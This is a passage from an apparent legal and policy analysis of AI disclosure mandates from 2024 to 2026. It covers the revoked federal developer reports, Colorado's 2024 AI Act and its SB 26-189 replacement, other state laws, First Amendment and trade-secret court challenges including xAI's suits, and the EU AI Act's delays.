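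Republican lawmakers and free-market groups argued that the Defense Production Act did not authorize these disclosure requirements. In March 2024, a House oversight subcommittee held a hearing on the order under the title "White House Overreach on AI". The critics' case depends on the Act's purpose. A survey of steelmakers helps the government learn whether it can get enough armor plate in a war, but test results for a commercial chatbot mainly concern the safety of a consumer product, which Congress had never asked the Commerce Department to regulate. The Supreme Court also expects clear permission from Congress before the executive branch decides a question of great economic and political importance.

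Defenders could reply that the power to collect information does not depend on a declared emergency, and that the order did not ban any model or require a license to build one. The armed forces were also starting to rely on commercial AI, so the government had a defense reason to ask whether the models were secure and reliable. The critics' argument seems stronger against a permanent reporting system than against an occasional survey, but no court ruled on either.

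Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, calling it dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that canceled 78 presidential orders and memoranda. He gave no specific reason there for ending the AI reports. Three days later he signed a new AI order, and the White House said Biden's requirements had been "unnecessarily burdensome" and threatened American leadership in AI. The administration made a similar argument about burdens in its December 2025 order against state AI laws.

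The duty ended the month before xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI counts as the first model over the threshold. The order had covered planned and current training as well as finished models, so the government could have learned about such a model before its release.

### Why the inventories outlasted the developer reports

The revocation affected the inventories as well, because Executive Order 14110 had also required them. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* cites that order as the source of its reporting duty, but the department kept reporting after Trump revoked the order. Brookings counts 170 law enforcement uses in the department's 2025 list.

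Agencies could continue their inventories because these had other legal support. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* cites the Advancing American AI Act and Trump's 2020 order, while the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the 2025 memorandum. The developer reports had no such support, because the Defense Production Act allowed a President to ask for information but did not require anyone to collect it. The reporting duty therefore depended on whether the President wanted the reports.

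The changes to OMB's memorandum also suggest that a statute helps a duty survive. The administration kept the inventories, which Congress had required, and removed the duties to notify individuals and let them opt out, which Congress had not required. But it also kept the right to appeal and human oversight without a comparable statutory requirement, so its own preferences mattered too.

Those preferences probably favored the inventories because Trump had started them himself and they cost companies nothing. The inventories were also useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, because a longer list can serve as evidence of progress. Trump had no such attachment to the developer reports, which his party had opposed from the start. Because these differences favored the inventories, as did their basis in statute, the comparison can't show how much the statute contributed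 on its own.

The order's revocation counts against the idea that low cost and overlap with existing practice are enough to protect a mandate. The proposed rule would have covered perhaps 15 companies, most of them very large. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let a federal institute test their new models before release, so some of the companies most affected were already sharing similar information. The White House still called the requirements burdensome. Because the reports were confidential, no outside researchers or customers had come to depend on them.

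Finishing the Commerce rule before January 2025 would have protected the reports only a little more. Repealing it through a second rulemaking could have taken months, but Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress and could have used the Congressional Review Act instead.

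## Colorado's AI Act and other state laws, 2024–2026

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to adopt a broad AI law. The act required companies to guard against discrimination by the software they use in consequential decisions, and to disclose a good deal about that software. The legislature postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, before any company had to comply. The replacement, SB 26-189, is narrower and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Rejected applicants will still get an explanation, and companies that buy decision software will still get documentation from the seller. But companies will not have to publish statements about their systems or report discrimination to the attorney general.

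### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI system was "high-risk" if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one. The act put duties on developers, which make or sell these systems, and on deployers, which use them.

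The act's central duty, which was not a transparency mandate, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact by race, sex, age, disability and similar characteristics. According to the summary in Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that followed the act's specific provisions gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. Supplying the required documents therefore also gave a developer some legal protection.

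Deployers also had to run a risk management program and complete a yearly impact assessment of each system. The attorney general could demand copies of both, but the public could not.

The disclosure duties were separate:

- Developers had to tell deployers what a system was for, what kinds of data they had trained it on, how they had tested it, where it fell short and what they had done about discrimination. They also had to supply material for the impact assessment, such as model cards.
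- Developers and deployers each had to post a public statement about their high-risk systems and how they managed the risk of discrimination.
- A developer that learned its system had probably caused discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers. A deployer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the attorney general.
- Deployers had to notify people before using a system to decide about them. After an adverse decision, they had to state the principal reasons, how far the AI system had contributed, and the type and source of the data, as Vote Smart's *SB 24-205* summarizes the provision.

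Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk program, the assessments and the public statement if they did not train the system on their own data. Most insurers were exempt altogether. In its *2024 End of Session Report CO Property Casualty Insurance* (2024), the law firm Hall & Evans credits itself and other insurance lobbyists with that exemption. The exemption was based on a 2021 state law that already regulated insurers' use of consumer data.

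### How Colorado replaced its own law

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the act on May 17, 2024, and published his reservations the same day. He worried about its effect on Colorado's technology companies, objected that it covered unintentional discrimination, and urged legislators to revise it. IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act* noted at the time that legislators reportedly planned to study and possibly revise the act before most of it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Opponents had more than 20 months to press for changes before any company had to comply.

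The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed Colorado's AI Act from the start. In December 2024, the software industry group BSA (2024) sent legislators a marked-up copy of the act that would have limited "consequential decisions" to those a deployer makes about a consumer's eligibility. In spring 2025, Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who had sponsored the act, introduced a bill to narrow it, but he withdrew the bill after negotiations failed. A last-minute attempt to move the act's start date also failed.

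Legislators tried again in a special session that August. They could not agree on how to divide liability between developers and deployers, so they changed only the act's effective date, to June 30, 2026. Werner (2024) wrote in a February 2026 update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* that the rest of the act remained largely intact.

The postponement gave the Colorado AI Policy Work Group time to write a replacement, and its draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), appeared in March. In April the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 act, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The replacement bill, SB 26-189, was introduced on May 1 and passed the Senate on May 7 and the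 House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The lawsuit may have hurried legislators, but it does not explain the new law's content, because the working group had finished its draft before xAI sued. A change of government does not explain it either. Rodriguez sponsored both laws and Polis signed both, and several Republican senators joined the second as sponsors. Colorado's 2024 act, like the EU's sustainability directive, was cut back by the people who made it. No applicant had ever received an explanation under the act, so it also had no users to defend it.

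### What SB 26-189 kept and dropped

The table compares the two statutes. "Tool" stands for what SB 26-189 calls covered automated decision-making technology, or ADMT.

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | None, though other discrimination laws still apply | Dropped |
| Risk management program | Deployers | None | Dropped |
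| Impact assessment | Deployers, every year | None | Dropped |
| Public statement | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Dropped |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, testing, steps against discrimination | Uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions for use and human review | Narrowed |
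| Notice of updates to deployers | No separate duty | Developers must announce material updates | Added |
| Notice before a decision | Purpose of the system, nature of the decision, contact details | That the company uses a tool, and how to learn more | Narrowed |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, system's contribution, types and sources of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the tool's role; on request, the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data | Narrowed, with a deadline and product details added |
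| Correction and human review | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable | Kept, with a different limit |
| Records | Deployers keep impact assessments for three years | Developers and deployers keep proof of compliance for three years | Changed and extended to developers |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | Any AI system meant to interact with consumers, unless obvious | None, but a separate 2026 act covers chatbots | Moved and narrowed |

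Colorado dropped most of the oversight disclosures that Söderlund emphasizes. These disclosures were the most likely to reveal a pattern of discrimination. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and can rarely tell whether a tool rejects women more often than men, but an attorney general who received reports from many companies might have noticed.

Deployers will also know less about the tools they buy. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires developers to describe a tool's known limitations and risks, but no longer requires them to describe how they tested it before sale. Unlike a large bank, a small landlord probably can't demand test results in its contract.

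The new law is broader in a few respects. It covers technology that computes a score or recommendation from personal data, whether or not it is considered AI, and it applies to small companies and nonprofits. It also voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discriminatory use of a tool. This could matter more to developers than any notice requirement, because they can no longer use such clauses to make customers pay for the developers' own discrimination.

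Several industries obtained special treatment. Holland & Knight (2026) lists accommodations for health care organizations, insurers, creditors, educational institutions and regulated medical devices that were "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 act. Colorado hospitals need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, but must make fuller disclosures when software determines who qualifies for financial assistance. Most patients therefore get less information than the notice in the sepsis example provides.

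Only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Until January 1, 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation (a "cure period") if the attorney general thinks a fix is possible, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general must report each January, starting in 2028, on cases brought and cure periods offered, but this requirement also expires on January 1, 2030, so legislators can expect only two reports.

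### A rejected loan applicant under each law

A woman applies to an online lender for a $12,000 loan. A program the lender bought from a software company scores her 41 out of 100, and a loan officer who sees the score turns her down. The score was low partly because a data broker supplied a record of an eviction case involving another woman with the same name.

Under the 2024 act, the lender would have told her in advance what the program was for. After the rejection, it would have given her the main reasons, including the eviction record, and told her how much the program had contributed and where the data came from. She could then have corrected the record and appealed the decision to a person. She could also have read the lender's public statement on how it managed the risk of discrimination. If the lender had discovered that the program discriminated against Hispanic applicants, it would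 have had to tell the attorney general.

Under SB 26-189, the advance notice can be a link beside the application form. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the lender must describe the decision and the program's role in it, explain her rights, and tell her how to request the sources of her data and the program's name, version and developer. She can correct the eviction record but not the score. The lender must offer human review only if that is commercially reasonable, and the statute does not expressly require it to give reasons.

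She would probably learn the reasons anyway, because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected borrowers to them. If the broker is legally a consumer reporting agency, another federal law requires the lender to name it. SB 26-189 lets the lender combine the state and federal disclosures in one letter. The main things she gains from the state law are details of the program and the chance of human review.

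No general federal law entitles a job applicant to an employer's reasons for rejecting him. The 2024 act would have given those reasons to an applicant whom software rejected after a recorded video interview. SB 26-189 guarantees him only a description of the decision and the tool's role, and whether he also gets the reasons depends on the attorney general's rules.

### The attorney general's rules

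SB 26-189 requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and consumer rights by January 1, 2027, the day the law's duties begin. The statute does not make that start date depend on the rules, although Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* describes it that way.

On August 11, 2026, Weiser's office published the first draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which would restore the duty to give principal reasons. A company could not simply cite its internal standards. If it relied on a risk score, it would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant pays a double deposit because software rated her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100. A company that could not explain how its tool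 influenced a decision would violate the rules.

The draft would also cover employers that fall outside New York City's Local Law 144 because they give a score and an interview equal weight. Its example of a proper explanation involves an employer that weights the two equally.

A rule that restores the requirement to give reasons protects it less than the 2024 act did. A later attorney general could remove it through another rulemaking, and a company could argue in court that the legislature deliberately left it out. The office could reasonably answer that the legislature told it to ensure that people receive "meaningful and understandable information", and that a rejection without a reason is hardly meaningful. But the statute's list of what an explanation must contain does not include reasons.

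A revised draft followed on October 6, about two weeks later than planned, and the office held a public hearing on October 26. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to the revised draft. The Chamber, the country's largest business lobby, wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser has said only that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and the Chamber points out that this does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection is fair, especially as Weiser leaves office in January 2027. But the statute has fixed the main duties and the start date since May, and most companies that make an honest mistake will have 60 days to correct it.

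Another dispute concerns when a tool "materially influences" a decision. Under the revised draft, the office would presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed the tool's output about the applicant and the decision agreed with that output. A company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its staff had independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber replies that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful loan officer may reach the same answer without relying on the software. That will sometimes be true, but only the lender knows how its officer decided, so without a presumption an applicant would have to prove how the decision was made, which she cannot see.

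The technology trade group CCIA (2026) would prefer a threshold like the one in California's rules on automated decisions, which cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. Those rules also begin to apply on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the California rules don't cover a business if a person who understands the output reviews it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Under that test, the woman with the wrong eviction record might receive no state notice, because a loan officer made the final decision.

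The Chamber also objects to naming every source of personal data, and would let companies give categories such as "public records" instead. A category would not help the loan applicant correct a wrong record, because she has to know which broker or court holds it. The statute also lists "sources" separately from types and categories of data. The Chamber's objection is stronger for data that has passed through several brokers, because a lender may not know where its supplier got a record. A compromise could require the lender to name its own supplier and the supplier to name the next one.

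Consumer groups think the proposed rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy organization, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in filing comments. EPIC called the rules a positive step but told the hearing that many of them "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". Under the right to rebut the presumption, for example, a company could decide that its staff had reviewed an application independently, send no explanation and leave the applicant unaware that there was anything to question.

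Business groups could answer that a company that decided independently of its software has no software influence to explain, and that the attorney general can inspect its records. But the duty to keep records applies only to companies whose tools the law covers, so a company that wrongly considers itself outside the law may have neither sent the explanation nor kept the evidence. Wright and colleagues found the same problem with New York's missing audits.

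### Utah, Texas, Virginia and California

Other states have also limited AI disclosure duties, sometimes by stopping a bill before it became law. In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed a bill much like Colorado's 2024 act. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden smaller companies and discourage investment. The veto left Colorado as the only state with an act of this kind.

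Texas narrowed its AI bill before passing it, dropping most disclosure to individuals but keeping some to a regulator. The first version, from late 2024, would have required private companies to produce impact assessments and detailed notices. The act that Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 mainly bans certain intentional misuses of AI. Government agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers must disclose its use in treatment, but private employers and lenders have no general duty to notify applicants. When the attorney general investigates a complaint, he can demand a description of a system's training data, performance measures and known limitations.

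Utah narrowed an existing mandate. Its 2024 law required people in licensed occupations, such as therapists and accountants, to disclose any use of generative AI to interact with clients. Other businesses had to disclose it when a customer asked. A 2025 amendment limited the duty on licensed occupations to high-risk interactions, such as those that involve sensitive personal data and advice on health, money or law. Other businesses now have to disclose only when the customer's request is clear and unambiguous. A therapist whose chatbot only books appointments no longer has to disclose it, which seems sensible, since a patient loses little by not knowing.

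In 2026 a Utah bill to make frontier developers publish safety and child protection plans failed after the White House opposed it. Its sponsor was a Republican and Republicans control the state, but that support was not enough to pass it.

California postponed a mandate and expanded it in the same bill. SB 942, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must offer a free tool for detecting content their systems made, put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and let users add a visible label. In October 2025, Newsom signed AB 853, which delayed these duties from January 1, 2026 to August 2, 2026, which was also the original start date for the EU's labeling duties. AB 853 also requires large online platforms to show users the hidden information from 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording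 devices to offer a similar mark from 2028. These later duties could make the postponed hidden mark more effective, because it is of little use if a platform removes it or never displays it.

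## Court challenges to compelled AI disclosure, 2024–2026

In September 2024, a federal appeals court ruled against the parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define hate speech, misinformation and similar content. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block AB 2013, the California law that makes developers of generative AI summarize their training data. xAI, which had sued to stop the law, has appealed. xAI also sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but the legislature replaced that act about five weeks later.

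A court ruling can be harder to reverse than a repeal, because a legislature can restore a repealed disclosure requirement but not one that violates the Constitution. A ruling against one state's law can also threaten similar laws in other states.

### How a court tests a disclosure law

The First Amendment limits the government's power to silence people or make them speak, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards for compelled speech. A court chooses among them by asking four questions.

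1. Does the law require a specific message? If so, it regulates the content of speech, and the court applies strict scrutiny unless an exception fits. The government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to serve it. If a less restrictive law would work, the government loses. Few laws pass.
2. Is the required speech commercial? The usual definition is speech that only proposes a transaction. Courts also consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, includes some statements about the terms of a possible sale, such as warnings in shops. Speech that isn't commercial gets strict scrutiny.
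3. Is the statement purely factual and uncontroversial? If so, the court can apply the lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer whose advertisement failed to mention that losing clients might owe costs. The requirement must be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.
4. What if the speech is commercial but *Zauderer* doesn't fit? The court then applies intermediate scrutiny, from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*. The government must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

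If a state required a company that sells sepsis alerts to publish its false-alarm rate, a court would probably treat the rate as a fact about a product and apply *Zauderer*. The company could ask for strict scrutiny if the state instead required it to explain whether its alert was fair to poor patients, arguing that this forced it to take a position in a political debate.

The Supreme Court made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use in 2018, in *NIFLA v. Becerra*. California had required certain pregnancy centers that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

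Lower courts have since disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying phones in their pockets, reasoning that the warning did not make shops take sides in a heated political dispute. But courts have rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Under those decisions, a scientific dispute can be enough to make a warning controversial, which matters for AI because experts disagree about many of its risks.

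### X Corp. v. Bonta: reports on content moderation

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, applies to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. They must post their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report twice a year. Under the original law, companies had to state in each report whether their terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism, misinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and include any definitions. They also had to describe their policies on those categories and count the posts they had flagged and removed under each. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

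X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued in September 2023. The trial judge refused to block the law. He applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that a company only had to report policies it already had and could choose not to define any of the categories.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the district judge in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). Judge Smith accepted that a company's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, but he treated its opinions about those terms differently. To complete the report the law required, for example, a company would have to reveal whether it considered posts about election fraud to be misinformation. He thought it made little difference that the law did not require a company to have a misinformation policy.

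California argued that the reports were only a transparency measure about a product. Smith replied, "transparency into what?" He imagined a law requiring platforms to disclose their managers' political affiliations. Some customers would find that useful in choosing a platform, but he thought its usefulness could not turn political information into commercial speech.

The court therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the category reports would probably fail it, because California could have required less disclosure. For example, it could have required a company to say whether it moderated a category without defining the category, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. The court did not say it would uphold either alternative. California had not argued that the reports could survive strict scrutiny, so the case is limited evidence of how a better-defended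 law would do.

The two sides settled in early 2025. They agreed that the three provisions on content categories violated the First Amendment, and California agreed to pay almost $350,000 of X's legal fees, according to Courthouse News. The trial court made the settlement final in March and permanently barred enforcement of those provisions, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Xed Out*. California said it would enforce the rest of the law, which still requires companies to post their terms, report changes to them and describe how automated systems and human reviewers enforce them. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether those reporting duties were constitutional, and X did not challenge the duty to post its terms on appeal.

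### xAI's challenge to the training data law

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The twelve required items, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces, cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
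- how the data serves the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, with ranges allowed for the number
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a machine generates

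xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law compelled speech, was too vague and took its trade secrets without payment. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped California from enforcing the law against xAI during the case. To get one, xAI had to show that it would probably win.

Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. A customer might reasonably want to know whether a developer trained a model on medical data before relying on its medical answers. xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence the output of xAI's models, and quoted a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal answered that the phrase came from a labor federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute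 was meant to control a model's output.

The judge then applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising, although he said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual and uncontroversial. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief supporting California, argues that the Ninth Circuit expressly rejected that limit in the 2019 phone case. The nonprofit has the better argument below the Supreme Court because the 2019 decision addressed the same question, but the Supreme Court could still adopt the narrower view.

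The choice of test could decide the case. Under *Zauderer*, California needs to show only that the summaries are reasonably related to a substantial interest. Under intermediate scrutiny, it may also have to show that it did not ask for more than it needed. That is easy enough for the item on copyright, since a business customer may worry about lawsuits, but harder for the date a developer first used a dataset. Bernal wrote that with more evidence from both sides, xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits."

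xAI also argues that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries, so they cannot be commercial speech. This argument would threaten many ordinary labels. A drug company has no commercial reason to advertise side effects either, and disclosure laws exist largely because companies would rather keep such facts private. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its own brief in support of transparency about how companies build these systems. The institute's support is notable because its main work is defending free speech.

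On vagueness, Bernal found that the list of items probably made "high-level summary" clear enough. xAI had objected that the law did not define "dataset", but had used the word without difficulty throughout its complaint. The list is not exhaustive, though, and an open-ended duty also worried one of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest. She asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

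The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026, and had not published a decision by November 28. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the appeals court rules. AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary order, so even a win for California would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### The trade secret objection

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court recognized in 1984 that trade secrets can be property, and a secret loses its value once competitors know it. xAI says its choice of datasets is a trade secret. AB 2013, unlike California's frontier AI law SB 53, has no exception for trade secrets.

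In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) separates xAI's claim into two theories. The more ambitious one is that California is taking the secrets outright, as if it had built a road across xAI's land. Hattingh knows of no company that has won on this theory over a trade secret. The more conventional one is that the law regulates the secrets so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Under this theory, a court weighs the economic harm to the company, the public purpose of the law and whether the company, when it invested, could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

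xAI's best point concerns timing. The law reaches back to 2022, so a developer cannot avoid it by withdrawing an old model from California now. xAI also says it learned of the proposal only after a year in business. Hattingh answers that AI was a new industry in which companies should have expected regulation, and that California already requires disclosures about products from cookware to pesticides.

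The harm is more difficult to establish. A developer can state that it filters web pages without revealing how its filter works. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted summaries, and OpenAI's groups its data into broad categories such as public material, partners' data and synthetic data. Popular AI reports that xAI has posted a similarly broad summary. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals which data to collect. That could be true of an unusual source, but Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that Bernal found xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

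California has to argue that the summaries help customers without revealing enough to help competitors. This is possible, since a list of ingredients can help someone with an allergy and still not give away the recipe. But the more general the summaries become, the stronger the objection from Shen and colleagues that such summaries don't serve the people the law is meant to help. A developer that posts almost nothing may protect its secrets, but it also deprives California of evidence that the law is useful.

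### xAI's suit against Colorado

xAI sued Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, on April 9, 2026, asking a federal court to hold the 2024 act unconstitutional. The Justice Department moved to join on April 24, and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). It was the department's first intervention against a state AI law, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported.

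The Justice Department argued that Colorado's act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The act required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups, which the department said would push them to treat people differently by race and sex. It also exempted some discrimination intended to increase diversity. Both arguments concerned the act's rules on discrimination rather than disclosure, so a ruling for the department would not have decided whether Colorado could require explanations or public statements.

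The suit stopped enforcement without a ruling on any of these claims. Weiser joined the two challengers in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines because legislators might replace the act. A magistrate judge then protected companies from investigation and penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on the injunction (Bloomberg Law, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*).

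Colorado's replacement law, SB 26-189, contains neither the duty to prevent discrimination nor the diversity exemption, so little of what the Justice Department originally challenged remains. To challenge the replacement, xAI would need to amend its complaint or file a new one, and whether the company intends to do so is unclear.

SB 26-189 should also be easier to defend on free speech grounds. The 2024 act would have made companies publish statements about how they managed the risk of discrimination, a politically disputed subject. The new law mainly requires facts about a transaction, such as whether software played a part in rejecting a loan. Developers must also describe known limitations, which involves more judgment, but they give that description to a customer using the product, so it looks more like commercial speech.

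### Facts, policies and opinions about risk

Laws that require a company to disclose facts about its own product are the least exposed to a First Amendment challenge. Courts have upheld required labels on where meat comes from and whether lamps contain mercury, and AB 2013 has so far survived for similar reasons. But a requirement to disclose a fact can be vulnerable if the law gives that fact a disputed meaning. The glyphosate warning failed even though an international health agency had classified the chemical as a probable cause of cancer.

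A company's own policies are harder to classify. The Ninth Circuit suggested that a platform's existing terms may be commercial speech, but objected to California choosing the controversial categories a report had to address. A law that requires a company to disclose its rules as written is therefore safer than one that makes the company restate them under the government's headings. This is a problem for lawmakers because common headings let readers compare companies.

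Disclosure mandates are most vulnerable in court when they require companies to give opinions about risk. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that companies report on whether their online services could expose children to harmful content. AEI, a free-market think tank, linked that ruling to the X case as another defeat for compelled speech. Companies had to go beyond facts by judging which lawful content was harmful and explaining how they would reduce the risk. Because they were judging other people's speech, the decision may not extend to every kind of risk assessment.

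A 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, gives governments more room to require disclosure. Oregon requires drug companies to report certain price increases and the factors behind them to a state agency, which publishes the information unless it is a trade secret. The court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny and reversed a lower-court ruling for the industry on trade secrets. It treated a company's explanation of a price increase as economic information about a particular product, even though such an explanation involves some judgment and can embarrass the company.

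### Safety frameworks and incident reports

A challenger could compare a requirement to publish a safety framework with the reporting requirement that failed in the *NetChoice* case. The developer has to explain how it assesses and will address catastrophic risks, and experts disagree about how likely those risks are. The state also chooses which risks the framework must address, much as California chose the categories in AB 587. If a court applied strict scrutiny, the challenger could also argue that a confidential report to a regulator would restrict the developer's speech less than publication.

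California could answer that a framework describes the developer's own product and safety procedures in the developer's own words, and does not ask the company to judge anyone else's speech. Business customers may want the information before they build on a model. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than helping customers choose a social network, and Hattingh thinks that interest makes frontier laws more secure against trade secret claims. Confidential reports would not let outside researchers check whether a company's precautions make sense or whether it follows them.

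A court might treat parts of a framework differently. It could block a duty to state opinions, such as "The remaining risk is acceptable," but leave a duty to make checkable statements about what a company does, such as "We test every model for help with biological weapons before release." The X settlement similarly left the duty to describe enforcement procedures. A framework seems more vulnerable to a court challenge than a training data summary but less so than a report on hate speech.

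A requirement to file confidential incident reports is easier to defend because the reports describe something that happened and the company does not have to deliver a message to the public. In its appeal, xAI distinguished the Oregon case by stressing that Oregon required reports to the government, while AB 2013 requires public disclosure. That distinction gives California some help, because it would work against a developer that later challenged a confidential reporting requirement.

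An incident report could still be challenged in court, because a developer has to decide whether an event was serious enough to count. A form that asked the developer to estimate the danger would also require an opinion as well as facts. Sending the report to the government does not protect the requirement by itself. Companies also sent their AB 587 reports to the attorney general, although the Ninth Circuit treated those reports as public. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-oriented legal group, objects to compelled reporting more broadly, arguing that such laws often invade privacy and can take property in the form of trade secrets. Confidentiality answers much of the property objection, because a secret can keep its value if only a regulator sees it, but it does not answer the objection to government intrusion.

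PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association, has asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision. It questions whether a reporting duty should pass intermediate scrutiny merely because it aims to correct unequal information about a product. It also disputes the idea that companies in heavily regulated industries cannot reasonably expect to keep trade secrets. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). A ruling for PhRMA on intermediate scrutiny could make even requirements for confidential incident reports harder to defend.

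## The EU AI Act and the Digital Omnibus delays, 2024–2026

The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and most of its disclosure duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and to label deepfakes still started in August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market got only four more months to start marking the systems' output.

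### Who must disclose what, and to whom

Like Colorado's 2024 act, the AI Act puts separate duties on deployers and on developers, which it calls providers. A system is high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit or border control. It is also high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside safety check under the laws in Annex I.

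Leaving aside the rules on general-purpose models, the main disclosure duties are:

- Providers of high-risk systems write technical documentation for national authorities and for notified bodies, the organizations that certify products. The public does not see it.
- The same providers give deployers instructions for use, which cover accuracy, limitations and human oversight.
- Providers enter Annex III systems in an EU database. Most entries are public, but those on policing and migration are not.
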